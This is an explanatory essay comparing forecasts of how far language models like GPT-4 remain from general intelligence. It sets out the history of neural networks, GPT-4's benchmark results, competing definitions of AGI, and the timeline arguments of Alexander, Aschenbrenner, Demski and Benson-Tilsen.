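# Is the Route from Language Models to General Intelligence Much Shorter than the Route to GPT-4?

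## The question and the seventy years before GPT-4

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do. Researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines since the middle of the twentieth century. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, is a common marker of their progress. It is a language model. Language models are neural networks (large webs of simple computing units with adjustable connections) that first learn to predict text and then usually get further training to answer questions, reason and act.

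GPT-4 came about 67 years after the 1956 workshop that gave AI research its name. Some forecasters expect getting from GPT-4 to AGI to take far less time. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50% in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026. If AGI did arrive in 2030, the years after GPT-4 would make up less than a tenth of the time since 1956. That looks odd, because the last part of a hard problem is not usually the easy part. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of AI, gave a median date of around 2075 in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, though he described his numbers as little better than guesses. By his median, getting from GPT-4 to AGI would take about three quarters as long as getting from the 1956 workshop to GPT-4.

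### Years, effort and ideas

"Easier" can mean that the rest of the route requires fewer calendar years, less total research, or fewer new ideas. The route could be easier in one of these senses without being easier in the others.

When a field is growing, later years contain more work than earlier ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of machine-learning papers published each year has roughly doubled every two years, and OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Suppose that papers measure effort and that this doubling had gone on for the field's whole history. Every two-year period would then contain as much work as all the earlier years together, and after *n* further doublings the additional work would come to 2ⁿ − 1 times everything done before them. By 2029, six years after GPT-4, researchers would have done seven times as much work since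 GPT-4 as they did to reach it. An AGI built that year would have come quickly but taken far more research than GPT-4. Had the rate of work stayed at its 2023 level, the same sevenfold effort would have taken about twenty years.

The real history is messier, because papers vary in value and the field did not grow steadily. But a fast-growing workforce can cover a longer route in less time, and the remaining route may be longer. 80,000 Hours also expects each discovery to make the next one harder, so keeping a constant pace would take an exponentially growing number of researchers.

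Benson-Tilsen thinks people will first build AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, each as important as universal computation, search or gradient descent (the method of improving a network by many small corrections). Often one of these ideas can't be discovered until another has been, and in that case adding researchers barely helps. Two missing ideas of this kind could delay the field longer than a large amount of routine engineering. Benson-Tilsen thinks that some are missing, "though not super strongly". Even a route that needed no new ideas could still take years if it required more chips than anyone could make.

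### From the first neural networks to GPT-4

Neural networks are older than the name "artificial intelligence". In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified mathematical model of a neuron, and in the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The Dartmouth workshop of 1956 brought together a small group who thought that machines could be made to simulate every feature of intelligence. Most of the work over the following decades used hand-written rules and symbols, and little of it contributed directly to GPT-4.

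Funding and interest in AI collapsed in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, in slumps known as the AI winters. Between them, in 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which others had derived earlier. The procedure calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to the network's error, so that the connections can be adjusted to reduce it. But computers were slow and data scarce, so neural networks remained a minority interest for another quarter of a century.

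Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, became the dominant approach after 2012, when a network from Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, a network design that relates every word in a passage to the others. It can process the words in parallel during training, which suits modern chips. OpenAI trained GPT-1, a Transformer, in June 2018, and larger successors followed in 2019 and 2020. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported that day in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*.

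So "GPT-4 took seventy years" is one of several true statements about how long it took. By 7 October 2026, about 3.6 years had passed since its release. The last column below gives that time as a share of each earlier interval.

| Starting point | Date | Years to GPT-4 | Time since GPT-4, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model neuron of McCulloch and Pitts | 1943 | about 80 | under 5% |
| Dartmouth workshop | summer 1956 | about 67 | 5% |
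| Backpropagation paper | October 1986 | about 36 | 10% |
| Deep learning's win in image recognition | autumn 2012 | about 10.5 | 34% |
| Transformer paper | June 2017 | 5.8 | 62% |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 4.8 | 75% |

Anyone who forecasts AGI from elapsed time has to defend a starting date. The time since GPT-4 is very short compared with the decades between the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and GPT-4. But if the count starts with the Transformer in 2017, the field has already spent more than half as long on what comes after GPT-4 as it spent getting there. If AGI arrived at the end of 2028, the route from GPT-4 to AGI would be no shorter than the route from the Transformer to GPT-4.

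### How the models learn

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The network predicts what comes next in a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the network's connections to improve its guess. After repeating this over trillions of pieces of data, the network has a great deal of knowledge and some ability to reason. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, the model's abilities seem to come mainly from this stage.

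A pretrained model is awkward to use, because its training text contains wrong answers as well as right ones, and a question may prompt either. Developers therefore train it further on human feedback. People compare the model's answers and judge which are most useful, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers like those. This training changes the model's behaviour more than its ability. On the multiple-choice exam questions in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 did equally well on average with and without it.

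The early reasoning models added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematical puzzle, and writes out a chain of reasoning. If the final answer is right, the developers adjust the model towards that kind of reasoning, and the cycle repeats. According to 80,000 Hours, this did not seem to work before 2023 because each step was so unreliable that the model seldom reached a correct answer to reinforce. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained this way. o1 scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. The test consists of science questions that people with doctorates in the subject can mostly answer and other people cannot, even with half an hour of web searching.

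In a written debate with Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Abram Demski explains why the later stages of training extend what the method can achieve. A model that only imitates text can at best do what humans can produce plenty of examples of. Human feedback raises that limit to what humans can recognise as a better answer, since judging is often easier than doing. Training on checkable problems raises it again, because no human has to produce or judge the answer, although this training directly covers only tasks that a program can grade.

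Did GPT-4 itself need new ideas? OpenAI's report contains one piece of evidence that it needed few. Before the model had finished training, the company predicted its final error on a body of computer code, using a formula it had fitted to much smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the error in predicting the next piece of text, C is the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), c is the error that remains however much compute is used, and a and b are constants. The prediction was accurate even though the small models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, as one would expect if GPT-4 was mostly a scaled-up version of them. OpenAI still spent two years rebuilding its training software and designed a supercomputer for the job with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure. This last part of the route therefore seems to have needed few new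 ideas but a lot of work. However, OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, data and training method, so outsiders cannot count what was new in them.

Whether training on checkable answers counts as a new idea is also a matter of taste. 80,000 Hours treats it as one of the new "drivers" of progress that have appeared every year or two, and puts the Transformer and deep learning in a higher class of advances that arrive about ten years apart. The record since 2018 is encouraging if AGI needs only more of the frequent advances, but a few years is a short time if it needs several of the rare ones.

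### What GPT-4 could do at release

GPT-4's exam results made it famous. OpenAI reported that it scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, around the 90th percentile of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the 10th. GPT-4 also scored around the 88th percentile on the law-school admission test and the 99th on the verbal part of a graduate-school admission exam. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, it answered 86.4% of questions correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5.

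The 90th percentile reported for GPT-4 on the bar exam was too generous. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that it came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile of first-time takers and about the 48th percentile of those who passed. On the essays alone, it scored at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how OpenAI had graded the written parts. Scoring near the middle of those who passed is still remarkable for a program with no special training in law.

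The same tables contain some very poor results. GPT-4 scored below the 5th percentile of competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and solved 3 of 45 hard problems on a site where programmers practise for job interviews. It reached the 89th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, but only between the 6th and 12th on a contest for pupils in their mid-teens that requires more ingenuity. Its broad knowledge helped a great deal on some exams but very little on others.

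OpenAI acknowledged several other limits. GPT-4 invented facts and made simple reasoning errors. It had little information about events after September 2021. The standard version could take in 8,192 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, and a larger version about 50 pages. It did not learn from experience, so whatever a user taught it in one conversation was gone in the next. 80,000 Hours compares GPT-4 to a bright new colleague who answers a question or two on the first day and then leaves the company. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a retrospective on the series, singles out the invented facts, the short context and the inability to learn after release.

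### Where the route ends

How much of the route remained after March 2023 depends on what counts as general intelligence. The term AGI spread from around 2007, when, according to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, Ben Goertzel introduced it to contrast with programs that do one thing, such as playing chess. The same year, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg defined it more precisely as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition treats this ability as a matter of degree and sets no threshold for AGI, and later writers have chosen very different thresholds.

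By the most generous definition, GPT-4 was already a general intelligence. Matuschak, an independent researcher, called it "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" in his public notes, reasoning that it did almost any short intellectual task at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. The forecasting site Metaculus sets a somewhat higher standard in its question on "weak" AGI, which requires a single system to pass several tests that a college-educated person would find easy, including school-exam questions and a video game. Matuschak thought GPT-4 nearly met this standard and that the main obstacle was the speed required for live play.

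*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with tests adapted from human psychology. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scores 27%, with zero in four of the ten areas that make up the total. The definition requires a model to match the adult in every area, so high scores in one cannot make up for a zero in another. A model can therefore outscore most law students and still be far from AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares such definitions, notes that the systems in the 2025 study fail because they don't match the adult in every area, with long-term memory among their worst gaps.

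Other definitions are based on the work an AI can do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, define general intelligence as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. 80,000 Hours uses a much stricter standard, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The same article also uses a looser definition, an AI that can do most remote work, when it extrapolates from the revenue of AI companies, so a reader using its dates needs to know which definition applies.

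Benson-Tilsen's definition is the most demanding of these, and it does not mention exams or jobs. By AGI he means something that has very large effects on the world the way humanity has, by working out how to make discoveries, making a great many, and using them to build powerful artefacts. He writes that a narrow program that found a way to build objects atom by atom could be just as dangerous but would not qualify. A system that did every office job by recombining what people already know might not qualify either. His date of 2075 and 80,000 Hours' date of 2035 differ partly because they use different definitions of AGI.

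Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even within one definition, the framing of the question moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. Definitions do not explain the whole dispute, however, because Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

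## The argument that most of the distance has been covered

Many sceptics think that language models will never become AGI and that it will take a new paradigm, a different basic approach to building AI. They often conclude that AGI is too far away to worry about. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes that conclusion in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants, for the sake of argument, that language models aren't enough. How far away AGI is then depends on how different the new approach has to be, because its inventors could reuse much of what researchers learned on the way to GPT-4.

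### Landmarks and common ancestors

Alexander lists the discoveries that he thinks led to today's language models. The last column below gives the gaps between them.

| Landmark | Date | Years since the previous landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | – |
| Multi-layer perceptron (a network with layers between input and output) | 1967 | 8 to 17 |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 43 |
| Transformer and language models | 2017 | 7 |
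| Training on human feedback, chatbots | 2022 | 5 |
| Chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer) | 2024 | 2 |

More than half of the seventy years this list covers passed between 1967 and 2010, when no landmark was reached. Progress since then has been quick, and half of the landmarks date from the past ten years.

Alexander then arranges the discoveries as an evolutionary tree. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 shares a recent ancestor with every other chatbot and only a distant one with everything else descended from the multi-layer perceptron. AGI will have a place on this tree too. He thinks it will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and probably deep learning, which seems to him a reasonable way to implement the brain's learning methods on computer hardware.

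Even well-known critics of language models put the fork quite late. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but not language models, so its branch would split off between 2010 and 2017. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. A tree can't show such a combination very well, because its branches never rejoin.

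If such a successor branched off just before 2017, it would share with today's models about 60 of the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop, but only three of Alexander's six landmarks. These figures don't measure how long the new branch would be.

To estimate that length, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual mathematical form, if something has lasted *t* years, the chance that it will last at least *s* more is:

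P = t / (t + s)

The chance is one half when *s* equals *t*. Language models are nine years old, so there are even odds of an equally big advance by 2035. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so there are even odds of an advance as big as that by 2042. The chance that the advance has already come is one in four when P is three quarters, which makes *s* a third of *t*. That is three years for an advance as big as language models and a little over five for one as big as deep learning. Alexander points out that people who think language models are enough expect AGI about that soon. The formula also gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as big as language models, or more than 48 for one as big as deep learning.

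Alexander argues that even if the next paradigm is harder to find than the last, it may not take longer, because fields usually gain researchers as discoveries get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI research has been growing unusually fast. He also thinks developing a new discovery could take less than the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, because the field spent most of that time building bigger models and computers, which it now has.

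The falling price of computing supports him on this point. In a discussion of Steven Byrnes's post *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, one participant estimated that the computing a human brain does in a lifetime costs about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At those prices, many groups could afford to test a new method at the scale of a brain. The same participant thought that cheap computing and growing investment alone should not raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%, though the success of language models adds to it.

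Alexander's boldest claim is that if language models stopped improving, a new paradigm would start from the level they had reached and improve at the same rate. If bigger models stopped getting better, he expects that progress would resume after a few months of confusion, while companies tried out proposals they already had. He therefore recommends that even people who doubt that language models can reach AGI extrapolate from those models.

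But a new kind of system might begin far behind language models. Byrnes, who expects AGI to work more like a brain, argues in *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* that most of the work goes into making such a system "relevant at all". If he is right, the system could look useless for most of its development, and the progress of language models would be little evidence of when it will arrive. One reply was that developers might combine the new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual. That would help Alexander's case, but the new method doesn't exist yet, so nobody can tell how well the two would combine.

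### Two problems with a list of landmarks

Alexander drew up his list knowing which line of research had succeeded, and other people would choose differently. His list leaves out backpropagation, the procedure for correcting a network's connections. Adding the 1986 paper that popularised it would split the 43-year gap into gaps of 19 and 24 years. The dates can also be chosen differently. *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, puts the spread of chain of thought around 2022, when people asked models to reason step by step. Alexander's date of 2024 fits models trained to reason this way. Using the earlier date removes the last gap in the table.

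Hindsight raises a worse difficulty. In 1990 few people would have picked neural networks as the research to watch. A future historian of AGI might likewise list among its origins some work that almost everyone now ignores, and then the fork would lie much further back than Alexander supposes. This weakens his estimate of the distance covered more than his picture of research as a branching tree, because if the successor does use deep learning, its builders will inherit deep learning whatever other work they also need.

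The landmarks also differ greatly in size. Training a language model on human feedback made it much more useful, but it was a far smaller advance than deep learning. Alexander partly allows for this by making separate estimates for an advance the size of language models and one the size of deep learning. But each estimate rests on a single interval and assumes that one advance will be enough. Suppose AGI needs two advances, one after the other, and each independently has a one-in-four chance of arriving within three years of when people start looking for it. The chance that both come that quickly is about 6%. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks AGI needs several new ideas, would expect a much longer wait than Alexander's figures suggest.

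### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation to 2027

Aschenbrenner measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms, so he doesn't need to choose landmarks. He counts the growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and compares the four years before GPT-4 with the years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027.

Aschenbrenner starts with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It took about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, and GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He puts the increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or three and a half to four orders of magnitude, and adds one or two more for better algorithms. He thinks the models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student over the same period.

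Next he extends the trends. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and the gains from better algorithms had been about as large.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| More efficient algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
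| "Unhobbling" | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

At the yearly rates he gives, the nearly five years between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027 would add a little under five orders of magnitude. That is near the bottom of the range for GPT-2 to GPT-4.

"Unhobbling" is Aschenbrenner's word for removing simple obstacles that stop a model from using what it has learned. He cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks that require a model to act rather than just answer. The raw GPT-4 model completed 5% of them. The same underlying model completed 20% with the further training it had received by its release, and nearly 40% with later training and better tools.

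The remaining obstacles in 2024 included language models' lack of long-term memory, their inability to use a computer as a person does, and their tendency to answer without thinking. Aschenbrenner expected large gains from longer thinking. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would correspond to months. Research on the board game Hex had shown that a program could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using about sixteen times as much compute during play. If language models behaved similarly, ten thousand times as much thinking might be equivalent to about a thousand times as much training compute, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

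Aschenbrenner concludes that a second jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could produce AGI by the end of 2027. By AGI he means a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He admits that his error bars are large and that progress could stall if developers run out of text to train on.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from compute to ability. Compute can grow exponentially for years, but that trend doesn't show how many orders of magnitude separate a model with the ability of a smart high-school student from one with the ability of an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that comparing models with schoolchildren is "difficult and flawed", but his predicted date depends on that comparison.

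Aschenbrenner has an answer for people who find it suspicious that AGI should come in this particular decade. He thinks we should be uncertain about how much effective compute AGI needs, and not directly about the year. He expects effective compute to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude during the 2020s, whereas Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, gave only 1 to 1.5 per decade even at its best. If we have no idea where in a wide range of compute AGI lies, we are more likely to reach it while compute is growing quickly. He expects growth to slow sharply by the early 2030s, because a company can raise its spending from a million dollars to a hundred billion only once. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he thinks it could be a long way off.

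### The forecast in October 2026

The forecast has about fifteen months left, so nobody can yet say whether its main claim is right, but some of its parts are easier to check.

Computing power seems to be growing roughly as fast as Aschenbrenner expected. In his 2025 dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, Demski quotes an estimate by Vladimir Nesov that the raw compute of the largest training systems was growing about 160-fold in four years. That is 2.2 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the two that Aschenbrenner thought very likely by the end of 2027. But this is one analyst's estimate, and it doesn't measure the ability of the models.

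Aschenbrenner's guess about thinking time soon came true. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and to correct their own errors, and within months OpenAI released o1, which it had trained in much this way. He also expected models to match specialists within a generation or two on GPQA, the test of difficult science questions. When he wrote, Claude 3 Opus was scoring about 60% and specialists about 80%. In December 2024 OpenAI reported 87.7% for o3, the successor to o1.

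The shortage of text hasn't stopped progress either, at least according to Alexander, who wrote in 2026 that language models still seemed to improve with scale.

The agent that works like a colleague took longer to appear. In mid-2025, a year into the forecast, a reader of the dialogue complained that Claude made terrible decisions when it ran a vending-machine business and that no model had finished Pokémon without people adjusting its tools along the way. Demski blamed some of the trouble with Pokémon on memory. Claude had to keep summarising its actions to free up space, so it couldn't notice that it was repeating itself. These trials are too old to show what agents can do in late 2026, but they show that a model could match specialists on an exam and still do a job badly. Aschenbrenner was therefore right early about exam performance, but his date depends on abilities that exams don't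 measure.

### Demski's ladder and the rising water

Demski, who works on AI safety, started from a similar ladder of school levels. The two versions make an interesting comparison.

| Model | Release | Level in Aschenbrenner's essay | Level in Demski's dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | – | Elementary school |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Preschool | Middle school |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Elementary school | High school |
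| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Smart high-school student | Undergraduate, in every subject |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | – | Graduate school, in every subject |

Both scales show the models improving fast, but they place GPT-2 roughly eight years apart in a child's life. Demski also adds caveats to his scale, such as GPT-4's elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic.

Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if such steady progress stopped around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument in its original form.

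His better argument is that the companies have already changed their methods twice when they needed to. OpenAI added training on human feedback for ChatGPT in November 2022, and training on problems with checkable answers for o1 in September 2024. Each change raised the limit on what the models could learn. Demski had worried that the companies were too attached to one method to replace it, but he changed his mind because of o1.

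Demski makes a similar point about data. Language models need far more language than a child hears, which might mean that they learn in a fundamentally worse way. He used to think so, but changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on about as much language as a human learns from. Entrants got Transformers to about the level of GPT-2 by adjusting the design and going over the same text more often. Benson-Tilsen didn't see why matching such a weak model should impress anyone. Demski replied that the entrants had small budgets and that his old view implied even this was impossible.

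Another participant in the debate objected that Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming of language models, but there would always be another shortcoming that nobody had thought of. Demski answered that when an attempt fails, capabilities researchers can look at what went wrong and try again. He thought safety research was harder in this respect, because the first unsolved problem in a superintelligent system could be fatal.

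Being able to retry is a good reason to expect eventual success but a much weaker reason to expect it soon, because every round takes time. The two changes of method came 22 months apart, so ten more at that pace would take about eighteen years. Retrying also requires researchers to notice the failure. Benson-Tilsen thinks benchmarks mostly consist of short tasks with clear answers and so miss much of what matters in general intelligence. But Demski thinks researchers can build a test for almost any weakness they can describe, including his own difficulty getting a model to apply mathematics to his new ideas.

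Demski explains why he expects AGI soon by imagining two people watching water rise behind a dam. The water was less than an inch deep for a long time, though it was growing exponentially, and it is now several feet deep. One person fears that it will soon come over the top, and the other replies that it has always been rising and that the dam is very high. Demski argues that the long shallow period is no reason to feel safe, since an exponential curve looks flat for most of its length. He concedes that people also disagree about how to measure the water.

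Benson-Tilsen replied that the recent progress came from a different source, the store of human writing, and that models already have full access to it. Demski thought that many of the gains from that source were still to come. He also suggested that they might set off a further surge of progress, if models that had absorbed all of human research could help people put it to use.

During the dialogue, Demski lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would start improving itself at an explosive rate before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. He had worked out that there was time for only one or two more changes of method before AI assistants would need to be capable of major innovations. The alternative was for bigger models to get there without new methods before the money ran out around 2028. He doubted this would happen, and put the chance of superintelligence by July 2030 at no more than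 10% if the only change was a 568-fold increase in the scale of training. His case for a short route therefore relies much more on new ideas than Aschenbrenner's does.

### Brooks's evolutionary timetable

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that language, expert knowledge and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive its surroundings and move about in them, because perception and movement took most of evolutionary history to develop. He put the first single-celled organisms about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form about 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old.

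If we scale his timetable to the seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop, vertebrates appear about eleven years before the end, humans in the last eighteen days, and writing in the last hour. An observer who judged the remaining distance by the time already spent would have badly misjudged how soon humans would appear. People who expect AGI soon have in mind this kind of history, in which the foundations take ages and the impressive abilities then come almost at once.

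Language models, however, acquired these abilities in the opposite order, writing essays and passing law exams without ever having moved through a room. If Brooks was right about what is hard, AI researchers have done the quick part and still have most of evolution's work ahead of them. But the models' success also casts doubt on his reasoning. He thought language and expert knowledge were simple for a creature that could already perceive and move, and the models picked up a good deal of both without those abilities. They learned from the writings of people who had them, though, so they may still have depended on perception and movement indirectly.

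Evolution's timetable is a poor measure of difficulty. Natural selection wasn't directed at producing scientists, and it may have taken billions of years to produce something engineers could build in ten, or quickly produced something that would take them much longer. How much the missing physical skills matter also depends on the definition of AGI. Aschenbrenner accepts that robotics may take longer but doesn't think this would delay an AI that does research at a computer. Brooks's argument would still be a problem for him if people get their understanding of the world from living in it. Demski keeps a longer timeline alongside his short one partly because he had expected a machine that could converse this fluently to understand much more than language models do.

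## The argument that the hardest part is still ahead

Conversation may take less understanding than Demski and most other people had thought, which would explain his surprise. In that case the fluency of language models is weak evidence that general intelligence is near. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made this point to him in their dialogue, as part of a longer argument that researchers probably still lack important ideas.

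### Benson-Tilsen's premises

Partway through the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen wrote his argument out in numbered steps. In plainer words, they are:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, meaning ideas about how a system should learn and think.
2. Computers don't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Before looking at other evidence, we should therefore think AGI is probably a long way off.
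3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
4. So we should be fairly uncertain about when AGI will come, leaning somewhat towards earlier dates.
5. Someone that uncertain should spread the forecast over a long period.

His own forecast is spread out in this way. In his 2023 *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving in the next ten to fifteen years and a further 40 to 45% in the 45 years after that. Both figures average about 1% a year or less.

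In the 2025 dialogue, Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030. Demski had given 50 to 60% for AGI by about then, but ended the dialogue at about 30%. Benson-Tilsen wrote that he would still have disagreed with an estimate of 15% but wouldn't have found it so strange. He couldn't see what in current AI would lead anyone to think AGI was more likely than not to arrive in one particular five-year period.

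Benson-Tilsen supports the first premise with evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Evolution tried a huge number of designs in parallel over a very long time and tested each one over a whole life. If a mutation slightly changes how a brain learns, natural selection will favour it even when the benefit takes twenty years to build up, as long as the adult leaves more descendants. AI developers get most of their feedback from short tasks and try new methods in small training runs before they pay for a big one. He expects this to make human researchers about a million times faster than evolution, but also expects lopsided results, with systems doing well where feedback comes quickly and badly elsewhere.

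Evolution's long search is a good reason to think that brains contain many clever mechanisms. But we can't infer from it how many of them an engineer would need, because a process without foresight may take a very long time to find even a simple idea.

The second premise may also be wrong, because a model could learn the missing ideas in training without researchers having to find them first, just as GPT-4 learned English grammar without anyone programming in the rules. Benson-Tilsen considers two versions of this objection. The first is that a big enough network could represent whatever general intelligence consists of. He replies that it doesn't matter whether such a network is possible if training never arrives at it. The second is that the training text already contains the necessary ways of thinking, since people who had them wrote it. He doubts this because mathematicians publish a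 cleaned-up proof and leave out the false starts and the half-formed ideas they dropped after a second. Even the few who wrote about how they think, such as George Pólya, could observe only a small part of their own thinking.

Demski agreed that much of their disagreement came down to this. He thinks training can go beyond what people wrote down. In the dialogue he predicts, but does not show, that if developers keep rewarding a model for proving harder theorems, at some point it will be able to improve only by inventing new abstractions while it works on a problem. If he is right, the number of ideas researchers can name is a poor guide to how many their systems have.

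Another way to build AGI without having the ideas would be to simulate evolution on a computer. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that enough computing power would let people run an evolutionary process big enough to produce AGI. In *Views on when AGI comes*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that this would work eventually, but he expects the first attempts to produce almost nothing. The shortcuts that make a simulated world feasible to run would, he thinks, probably also remove whatever made the real world so productive.

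### The missing update

When GPT-4 proved able to discuss law and chemistry, people who had thought this required general intelligence could draw two conclusions. One is that GPT-4 was more generally intelligent than they had expected a program to be. The other is that such discussions require less general intelligence than they had thought. Benson-Tilsen endorses both and calls the second "a missing update", meaning a change of belief that people often fail to make in response to the evidence.

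Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes it clear how much this can matter. Let G mean that a system has the main ingredients of general intelligence, and F that it converses fluently:

P(G | F) = P(F | G) P(G) / [P(F | G) P(G) + P(F | not G) P(not G)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before meeting the system we think it has a 1% chance of having G, and that a system with G would be fluent 90% of the time. If only one in a thousand systems without G would be fluent, hearing it talk fluently raises the chance that it has G to 90%. If one in five would be fluent, the chance rises only to about 4%. Before language models existed, nobody had a good way to know which of these two rates was closer to the truth.

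There has to be an independent reason for raising that number, though. If we raised it after every success, no behaviour could ever count as evidence of general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen finds such a reason in how the models fail. If a person says sensible things about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, we can infer that they would recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar setting and could work out what changes when an assumption is dropped. He thinks this inference fails for language models because they can produce the same sentences without those abilities. Demski had run into this problem with category theory, though he hadn't repeated the test with a model trained to reason.

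Chess is a precedent. Commentators hailed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as the start of a revolution in AI. It won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and it couldn't do anything else. This showed that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence.

The names of tests can lead to the same mistake. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how programs surpassed the measured human score on a test called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and headlines then claimed that machines understood language better than people. Programs can often do well on such tests by learning shortcuts, statistical patterns in the questions that happen to go with the right answers, so a high score can reflect flaws in the test as well as the program's ability.

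Demski accepted that he had been surprised in the way Benson-Tilsen described, but he had also learned that much progress came from making existing systems bigger, when he had expected it to depend on rare, deep insights. He also worried that people would go on defining "creativity" as whatever AI couldn't do yet. In reply, Benson-Tilsen repeated his view that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't invent many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match existing models with 300 times less training data. Only the last of these is easy to measure. A proof of a famous theorem might not change his mind about the first, since he is asking for new concepts.

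I think the missing update is a good reason to give less weight to conversation and exam results, but it becomes a weaker reason each time someone needs it again. Someone who keeps finding that tasks need less general intelligence than they supposed should start to doubt their ability to tell which tasks need it, including the tasks machines still fail.

### From missing ideas to a long wait

Even if ideas are missing, the wait won't necessarily be long. Demski pointed out that the same reasoning would have put bridges far in the future, since steel doesn't arrange itself into bridges either. A bridge becomes much more likely once people are trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but answered that to predict the finishing date to within a few years, you need to know something about what the first bridge requires and how much of that is unsolved. He would want to see a working demonstration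 of the central elements before forecasting "a few years", and he thought Demski was unclear about whether language models were such a demonstration.

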